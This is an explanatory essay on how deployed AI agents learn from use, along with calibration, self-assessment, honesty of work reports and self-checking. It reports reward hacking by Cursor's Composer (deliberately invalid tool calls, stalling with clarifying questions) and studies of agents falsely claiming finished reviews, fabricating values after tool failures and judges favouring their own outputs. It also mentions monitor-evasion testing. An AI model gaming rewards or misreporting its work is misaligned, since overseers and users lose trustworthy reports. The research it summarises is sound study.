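Developers also train on some of what users type. Anthropic (2026) states that the training data for Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. The rules for businesses are stricter. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in, and it normally keeps the logs for 30 days to check for abuse.

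These rules exclude much of the experience that Patel wants models to learn from, namely what happens inside organizations. Companies have good reason for the rules, since a model that had memorized one firm's prices or customers might repeat them to a competitor.

### A convention learned on day 3

Suppose the shop had set up its agent with GPT-5.5 on April 24, 2026, the day OpenAI released that model to developers. On day 3, April 26, the agent works out that the database stores prices in cents and writes a note saying so. GPT-5.6 comes out on day 77 and GPT-6 Astra on day 133, and the shop switches to each at once. When would the fact about prices be stored in the model itself, rather than only in the shop's notes and files?

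The shop never opted in, so the session doesn't enter the training data, and OpenAI deletes its log around day 33. The convention is therefore missing from GPT-5.6, Astra and every later release, even though Astra's training data runs until April 30, four days after the discovery.

Even if the shop had opted in, the bare model would probably not have learned the rule, which takes up a dozen tokens among trillions. At Llama 3 70B's average of 0.075 bits per training token, the whole rule would get less than one bit. A careful developer would also want to filter it out, because it is private and wrong for many other shops. The model might learn the rule if it became public and many websites repeated it, which could happen if the shop published its checkout software and other firms adopted it. Even then, the shop would have to wait for a release with a later training cutoff.

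A new release can still improve how the shop's agent works. Suppose OpenAI notices that agents often report revenue a hundred times too high, and builds training tasks around price columns without units. The next model might then compare one stored price with the shop's website before adding anything up. It would get the revenue report right without knowing beforehand which unit the shop uses, though it would need a few extra steps each time. The model would have learned a general check from failures at many shops, but the unit this shop uses would still be recorded only in the shop's files.

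### Cursor's training on user reactions

The Tab model in the code editor Cursor comes closest to learning from use. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject.

In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

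Training uses a policy gradient, which estimates how each weight affects the average reward:

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R* × ∇log *π*_θ(*a*|*s*)].

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the model's action, *R* is the reward for it, and *π*_θ(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model with weights *θ* takes that action in that state. Updating the weights in this direction makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after every step Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

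Cursor also uses this approach for Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and releases the new version if its test suites show that nothing important has got worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but they are better evidence of learning from use than an improvement between two ordinary releases, where the developer may also have changed the training data, the methods and the amount of computation.

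Every user gets the same updated model, though. The Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. A programmer at the shop who makes 1,000 requests in a working day supplies about 250 of those 33 million, or fewer than one in 100,000. If this programmer rejects suggestions that treat prices as dollars and most other programmers accept them, training will move the shared weights toward the majority's choice. At best, the model can learn to infer the unit from the surrounding code. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would be a step toward learning on the job.

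### Daily training and pooled experience

Kokotajlo expected something like Cursor's method to spread to general models. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explained that in the *AI 2027* scenario, the developer adds another round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He called this a "janky" solution for early 2027 and expected something more elegant to replace it by the middle of that year.

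Cursor is already faster than that, since a five-hour cycle would allow about 34 versions a week. But it works in a field where feedback typically comes within an hour of an edit, whereas nobody will know for months whether the shop's more generous refunds brought customers back. General models also reach the public much less often. OpenAI has a label called "chat-latest" that points to the current ChatGPT model, and it moved the label to new versions on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, at intervals that grew from 27 to 62 days. OpenAI may well train more often than it releases, but users don't yet see anything close to weekly updates.

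In Kokotajlo's picture, each round also starts from the previous round's weights, so what the model learns in the first week remains in the tenth unless later training overwrites it. A new release can instead start from an older checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If training restarts from such a checkpoint, the new model has to relearn everything the previous version learned from its users, which is possible only if the company kept the data or uses the old model as a teacher.

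Patel goes further and proposes one model that combines what all its copies learn. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will improve mainly through use, and that each user will benefit from everybody else's sessions. In 2025 he had suggested that such a model might in effect become superintelligent quite quickly, even without better algorithms. Greenblatt replied that this might take longer if learning from few examples requires a lot of computation.

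Pooling works better for skills than for facts. A model could learn from a thousand shops how to read a returns policy carefully. To make use of a thousand different policies, it would also need to know which shop it was working for, and it would have to keep each shop's policy from the others. Patel himself writes that the details of a particular deployment can't go into a shared training run. So a model that had learned from every job would still need something separate for each employer, such as notes or a small set of weights.

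### What gets lost between versions

New releases are sometimes worse at particular things. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved on nearly every benchmark that Google DeepMind reported but lost 0.7 points on CharXiv, a test of reading complex charts, which is too little to worry about. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5.5 held to its beliefs less often than Sonnet 5 when a user or its instructions pressured it to say something it believed to be false. It also answered more factual questions correctly than Sonnet 5 but gave slightly more wrong answers, because it declined less often. It did better than Sonnet 5 on most of the other honesty tests.

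Catastrophic forgetting could explain the lower CharXiv score, since Google DeepMind based 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, although a difference this small may also be noise. A model trained from scratch can't have forgotten its predecessor's abilities, because it never had them. This distinction won't matter to a customer whose charts are misread, but it should matter to the developer, because the remedies differ. Replaying old examples can protect an existing model's abilities. For a new model, the developer needs to test everything the old model could do, including abilities that nobody documented.

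A new model can also disrupt a customer's routine without being worse at anything. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. If the shop's agent processes refunds overnight, GPT-5.6 might have guessed how to handle an unclear case, while Astra might stop and wait until morning for an answer. That may be the better policy, but it would still leave the shop with a backlog.

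### Notes and adapters after a change of model

The agent's notes survive a change of model because any language model can read them, but they may not have the same effect. OpenAI warns that Astra can be more sensitive to instruction files, and strongly recommends checking them before switching. Unclear or conflicting guidance may cause it to pause early. A forgotten line such as "ask the owner about unusual orders", which the old model mostly ignored, could delay a tenth of the shop's sales after the switch.

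Notes about tools can also become outdated. On September 17, 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent that replaced the "write_file" tool with new tools for creating and editing files. The old version was due to shut down on October 5. An agent's note to save reports with "write_file" would have become wrong 18 days after the release.

An adapter, meaning a small trained addition such as LoRA's, is much harder to carry over to a new release because it only corrects the weights it was trained with. For example, the two-weight model that predicts delivery times, with *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 4, predicts 6 days for parcels sent abroad. They actually take 8, so the shop trains an adapter that adds 2 to *w*₂. The next release already has *w*₂ = 6 and correctly predicts 8 days without the adapter, but with it predicts 10. In a large model, the new weight matrices may also have different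 sizes, in which case the old adapter won't load.

The shop could keep the training examples and train a new adapter for each release. With a release every nine weeks, it would have to train and test an adapter nearly six times a year. This is a strong practical reason for a firm to keep its experience as text, or at least to keep the examples, even if adapters eventually work better than notes.

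### Testing a model that keeps changing

A fixed release lets people test the exact model that users will get. Before Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for misleading behavior and tested whether the model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring program noticing. The shop can test the new model on a hundred past refund decisions and keep the old one if the new one does worse.

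How long a customer can keep using a model depends on the supplier. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock will keep OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra until at least September 8, 2027, and Anthropic won't retire Fable 5 before June 9, 2027. Google gave customers of Gemini 3.7 Flash less time. By October 8, eight weeks after that model came out, Google was automatically sending their requests to 3.8 Flash.

A model can change after release while keeping its name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 with a bug that made them worse at understanding images. It fixed the bug three days later and advised customers who use images to repeat their tests. Even when a model stays the same after release, the public may not see any test results. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card, apparently breaking promises to governments. Google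 said it had tested the model before release and that the report was on its way.

Five hours is enough for automated tests but not for weeks of work by human experts. In the meantime, a model can learn to exploit its reward, as Composer did twice in training. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

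Such a drift is easy to miss if each version only has to be about as good as the last. If a test allows a drop of up to 2% and the editing rate falls by 1% with each update, every version passes, but after a week of 34 updates the rate is down by 29%. Comparing each version with a fixed one from months ago would reveal the decline, so a company that updates constantly still needs to keep some old releases for comparison.

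Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results. This is true when an agent avoids work, because users notice, but less true when it writes code with a hidden bug, which a user may accept and keep for months.

### The developer, the service and the deployed agent

A developer learns continually in a full sense. Cursor now counts broken tool calls as failures, and it can apply that lesson to every later version of Composer, even if it starts again from an old checkpoint. But we would expect a company with engineers, records and test suites to learn from its mistakes, so we learn little about AI from this.

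Over years of model releases, a service such as ChatGPT or Gemini also improves in lasting ways, partly because of how people use it. This counts as continual learning under a loose definition, but the service learns slowly, sometimes loses abilities, and mostly picks up what many users have in common. Cursor's Tab model is a stronger example because users' reactions change its weights within hours.

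The deployed agent doesn't learn from releases. On day 133, the shop replaces its model with a more capable one that has never seen its database, and gives the new model the existing files. If somebody deleted those files on day 134, the agent would have to work out the unit of the prices again, though it would probably need fewer queries than on day 3.

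## Whether models know when they are likely to be right

The shop's agent wrote down that prices are in cents because it thought this was right, and it would have written the same note if it had been wrong. A model needs three abilities to judge its own conclusions well, and it can have one without the others. It needs to state a confidence that matches how often it is right, give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, and predict whether it will succeed at a job before starting it.

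### Three measures of confidence

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. It is overconfident by 20 points. When confidence varies, researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80 to 90%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *n*_b in each bin *b*:

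ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b/*N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

All 100 answers fall into one bin here, so the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2.

A model can bring this error down to zero without knowing anything about individual answers. If it is right 70% of the time and states 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated. But if the shop's owner has time to check only some of the answers, these numbers don't help to choose which. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this, and therefore also reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, with ties counting half:

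AUROC = P(*p*_right > *p*_wrong) + ½ P(*p*_right = *p*_wrong).

A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower is better. Each of the four models below gets 70 of 100 answers right.

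| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 60 answers, 98% on the other 40 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

With the third model, the owner can check the 40 doubtful answers and find 24 of the 30 mistakes. The fourth model ranks its answers equally well but gives them all a confidence of 98% or 99%. Anyone with its past results could correct for that by reading 99% as 90% and 98% as 40%. The first two models wouldn't help the owner choose what to check even after such a correction.

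### Why training can reward guessing

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, the model first proposed an answer and then estimated P(True), the probability that the answer was correct. Its estimates improved when the prompt included several of its own attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. These predictions partly carried over to other kinds of tasks but were less well calibrated there.

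OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints this result and explains that the first stage helps calibration because it minimizes the usual language-model loss, the average of −log *p*. Suppose one continuation is right 70% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.76, while a model that gives it 70% has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Minimizing the loss therefore pulls the probability toward the true rate. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, which doesn't necessarily keep the probabilities accurate.

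Kalai and colleagues also argue that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). Without a penalty, *c* is 0 and any chance at all makes it worth answering. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, answering pays above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 9 points, above 90%. To set the threshold at *t*, the test should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and Kalai and colleagues propose stating *t* in the instructions.

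"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In one of its tests, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they state a confidence of 99%. A program that checks only the answer gives the same score whether the model adds "I'm 10% sure" or "I'm certain". Confident wording raises the score only if it can sway the grader, as it can with people and other models. Incentives do affect guessing, however. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving moderate credit for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without severely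 damaging performance, especially in larger models.

Recent models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy on short questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), yet had the best Brier score of the models tested, 0.103. Two of those models beat the human baseline, which was a single person, and newer models were not always better calibrated.

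Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an example of the trade-off that Kalai and colleagues describe. On factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, but it would have scored higher than Mythos 5 if only right answers had counted.

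### Forecasts for long tasks

Predicting success on a long task is harder than judging an answer, because the agent has to foresee many steps and what could go wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first tested short tasks, asking models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve.

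Models then chose whether to accept each of nine contracts in sequence, which paid $1 for a solved problem and cost $1 for a failure. The models could solve about half of the problems. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from the failures in its context and was soon accepting about half of the contracts, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 had similar failures in its context but hardly changed its decisions. A record of past failures can therefore improve an agent's decisions, but only if the model uses it.

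On 499 longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking solved tasks above failed ones at the end than at the first step.

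In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
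| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the solution than after, though with 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. A plausible-looking solution may well distract a reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing the solution because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. It raised this to 82% after reading code that looked sensible but failed.

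Lower confidence didn't always mean better judgment. The estimates for Opus 4.5 averaged 58% a quarter of the way through the tasks and 17% three-quarters of the way through, but they fell by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about 12 points for code that failed and 11 points for code that worked. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but it was no better at telling working code from failing code.

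A similar gap between forecast and result appears in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of settling them. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 settled conjectures, but it settled nine (10.3%).

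The model's probability estimates had an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. But their AUROC was 0.714. The model settled 24% (4 of 17) of the conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 7% (5 of 70) of the rest, so a mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the first group. With only nine successes, though, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

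Some of the overconfidence arises because the model picked the problems it rated highly, and such a list tends to include the ones it overrated. Even a forecaster whose errors cancelled out over all open problems would look overconfident on that list. But this selection effect can hardly explain a sixfold error, and Kaddour and colleagues found a large gap on tasks they drew at random.

### What models can report about their internal states

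A model might judge itself better if it could observe its own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can do this, using a method developed at Anthropic called concept injection. The experimenter adds a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity and asks the model about its internal state. The experimenter knows what was added, so they can check the model's report. Models sometimes reported accurately, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. Concept injection is unlike anything models encounter in training or ordinary use.

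In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into Qwen-32B, an open model, during the first turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before the second. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could not have inferred the injection from the text. Under some prompts, its later responses still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The pattern may simply have persisted in the model's stored representations, where later processing could read it, so the result doesn't require anything like the model watching its own thoughts.

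*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of the open model Gemma 27B and then allowed it to abstain. Without further instructions, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. When told to use a particular threshold, it adjusted when it abstained, but it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. So an explicit threshold like the one Kalai and colleagues propose can influence when a model abstains, but not precisely.

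These experiments suggest that models have limited access to their own states, which could help them tell whether they remember a fact or are making one up. This access helps much less with a long task, where success also depends on things outside the model. For example, the agent that saw only the espresso machine could accurately report how certain it was about the price column and still be wrong about the column.

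### A finished job whose tests fail

Suppose the shop's agent announces that the new checkout page is finished, but the tests fail. If the agent never ran the tests or misread their output, the error is misjudgment, because the agent believes what it reports. If it saw the failures and left them out, the error is misreporting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a soccer referee who honestly passes on a linesman's mistaken offside call.

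*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares agents' reports with regraded results, and points out that a contradiction proves the report was false but not that the agent knew it was. False reports tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure.

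False reports are common in ordinary use as well. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository. Everything it had checked was fine, so this looks like misjudgment.

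Other experiments show that whether agents report failures honestly depends heavily on the information they receive. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases. They did so mostly when nothing in the tool's response indicated a failure. Agents that were told about the failure reported it honestly. When the instructions included one extra sentence naming a failure state, agents fabricated about a tenth as often.

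An agent is more plausibly misreporting when it already has the evidence against its claim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. The agent didn't open every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

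Losing track of files in a long session could explain why an agent missed one or two, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Some agents may have trusted helpers that overstated their own work. That can't be the whole explanation, because misleading reports were also common when the researchers banned helpers. Smyth and colleagues don't conclude that the agents intended to mislead. They designed the tasks to bring out this behavior, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday work.

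Agents seem less likely to claim success falsely when someone else can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs. Agents falsely claimed success in 36% of them and admitted failure or handed over the task in 44%, and the rest were ambiguous. False claims occurred in 45 to 47% of failed airline and retail runs, but in 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result. The customer's replies may have corrected the agents' beliefs, or the agents may have avoided claims that the customer could disprove. The telecom tasks also differed from the others in other ways, which may have contributed to the gap.

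A developer could tell misreporting from misjudgment by asking the agent, before it writes its report, for a private estimate of the chance that the tests will pass. An agent that estimates 10% and then announces success is misreporting, but if it estimated 95% and the tests fail, it has probably misjudged its work.

Better error messages and more tests reduce misjudgment, while misreporting calls for training that rewards admissions of failure. OpenAI reported some success with such training on its earlier model o3, but Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. A model can also improve on one kind of honesty while getting worse on another. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but more likely to follow instructions to assert something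 it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

The shop can protect itself against both errors by having a program attach the test results to every report, so the owner would see the failing tests regardless of the agent's own assessment. This wouldn't catch work that passed every test but was sent to the wrong place.

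## Whether models can check and correct their own work

An agent's report can include test results only if somebody has written tests. For much of an agent's work nobody has, so the agent has to look for its own mistakes. This may work because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model that gets most of its answers wrong might still recognize the right ones. How much it helps depends on the task and on whether the model makes the same mistakes when checking as when answering.

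### Where checking is easier

Factoring is a standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them. The search gets much harder as numbers get longer, while multiplication stays quick even with hundreds of digits.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker may take minutes or hours to confirm a proof that took mathematicians years to find.

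No simple test shows whether an essay's argument is complete. To notice that it leaves something out, a reader has to know the subject about as well as a good writer would. Similarly, anyone can check the arithmetic in a business plan for a second shop, but the owner will find out whether the shop attracts enough customers only by opening it.

Checking a fact from memory is no easier than recalling it. If a model has no record of when the Leeds depot opened and guesses 1987, it has nothing to compare the guess with. It can look up the date, but the check then relies on an outside source instead of the model's own judgment.

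### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of how much a model's checking is worth. One model, *f*, writes many answers to each question, and a second model, *g*, scores them. The scores then determine how much weight each answer gets. In the simplest case, answers that pass get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. If *J*(*f*) is the average quality of all the answers and *J*(*f*_g) is their average quality after weighting, the generation-verification gap is

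gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*_g) − *J*(*f*).

When the same model generates and checks the answers, the gap measures how much it could improve through its own judgment alone. A gap of zero means its filter is no better than discarding answers at random. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest possible improvement, much as normalized gain does for an agent's experience.

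Suppose the shop's agent writes 1,000 answers to customers' questions, and 30% of them are right. A checker passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. That makes 270 right answers and 140 wrong ones, so 66% of the passed answers are right, a gap of 36 points over the agent's original 30%. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots, it might still pass 90% of the right answers but also pass 60% of the wrong ones, or 420. Then 39% of the passed answers are right, and the gap shrinks to 9 points. Testing the two checkers only on right answers would show no difference between them, because both pass 90% of those.

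A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the better checker, 243 right answers and 28 wrong ones would then pass both checks, so 90% of the answers that passed would be right. But if the second check misses the same errors as the first, all 140 wrong answers that passed the first check pass again.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from 2023 and 2024, using 128 answers per question. The results for two sizes of one model, Qwen-2, show how much it varies:

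| Task | Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 billion weights | 29.1% | less than 1 point |
| Trivia questions | 72 billion weights | 41.5% | less than 1 point |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 7 billion weights | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 72 billion weights | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The trivia results are expected, since checking gives a model no new facts. The Sudoku results are more surprising. Only the largest models gained anything from checking a completed 4 × 4 grid, even though this only requires comparing it with the clues and looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but hardly any checked Sudoku. A particular model may therefore be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle.

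In tests that paired different models, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because the stronger generator's remaining errors were harder to spot. So an agent that gets better at its job also needs to get better at checking. Combining different kinds of check also widened the gap. In one test of the largest Qwen-2 model, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three methods raised it to 3.7, since each method caught some errors that the others missed.

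### Errors in a model's own output

A model can also reread an answer and revise it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell. Accuracy can fall because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will change both. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the model makes a tenth of those wrong and corrects a tenth of the other 30, it ends up with 66 right answers.

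Such a model may lack the knowledge to see its error, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same error in either of two positions. In one version, the user's message contains the wrong step. In the other, the wrong step is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

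blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

Models recover from fewer errors in their own replies than from the same errors made by the user. The relative drop in recovery rate, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. With a drop that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

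These models could fix the errors in someone else's text, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced their blind spot for their own errors by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time after an error in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and in reasoning mode the rate was 89.4%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers usually submit only a clean final version, so the typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words like "wait" or "hold on" that signal a change of mind. The typical example contained 30 such words in one collection of reasoning text and 170 in another. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing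 to do with mathematics, but the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had apparently learned a general habit of self-correction.

In two small models, Tsui also found that internal activity differs between the model's own text and the user's. Shifting the activity toward the pattern for user text made the models correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" hardly shifted the activity in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

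Reasoning training has largely removed this weakness. It rewards a model for reaching the right answer after a long chain of thought, so a model that notices and corrects its mistakes along the way gets more reward. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than a user's. The 2023 finding is therefore a poor guide to how current models handle errors while they are still reasoning.

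The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to how often models miss their natural errors, because Tsui planted the errors and chose ones that models were often able to fix. When models were shown errors they had made and left uncorrected, but presented as someone else's, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower limit on what they could have caught, but there may still be a large share of errors that models can't detect in anyone's text.

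The shop could have a fresh copy of the model review the agent's work, presented as someone else's. This should help with errors that the model overlooks only in its own replies. It won't help when the model lacks the knowledge to spot an error, which may partly explain why Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents, which ran the same model as the agents they reviewed, greatly overestimated how much of the code worked.

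### Judges that favor their own answers

A reviewing model may also be biased toward its own work. Researchers call this self-preference, and it matters well beyond agents because developers routinely use models to grade other models' answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested it where a program could determine the right verdict. Judges read answers and decided whether each one met a definite criterion, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. Pombal and colleagues then looked only at criteria that the answers had failed, and calculated

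ratio = (share the judge wrongly passes in its own answers) / (share it wrongly passes in unrelated models' answers).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the software tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5, while a few judges were at or slightly below 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, so high accuracy across all answers can hide poor judgment of a model's own failures. On simple instructions like the one about commas, most ratios did not differ significantly from 1.

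Apparent self-preference may instead come from misunderstanding the problem. When GPT-5 fails a software test, it has probably misunderstood something, and it might pass anyone's answer that contained the same misunderstanding. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted when they controlled for task difficulty and judge quality. But in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that such misunderstandings explain most of the effect in older models. They repeated four earlier studies in which a judge chose between its own answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. The judge often still chose the worse answer, even though neither answer was its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after they subtracted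 the rate at which this happened.

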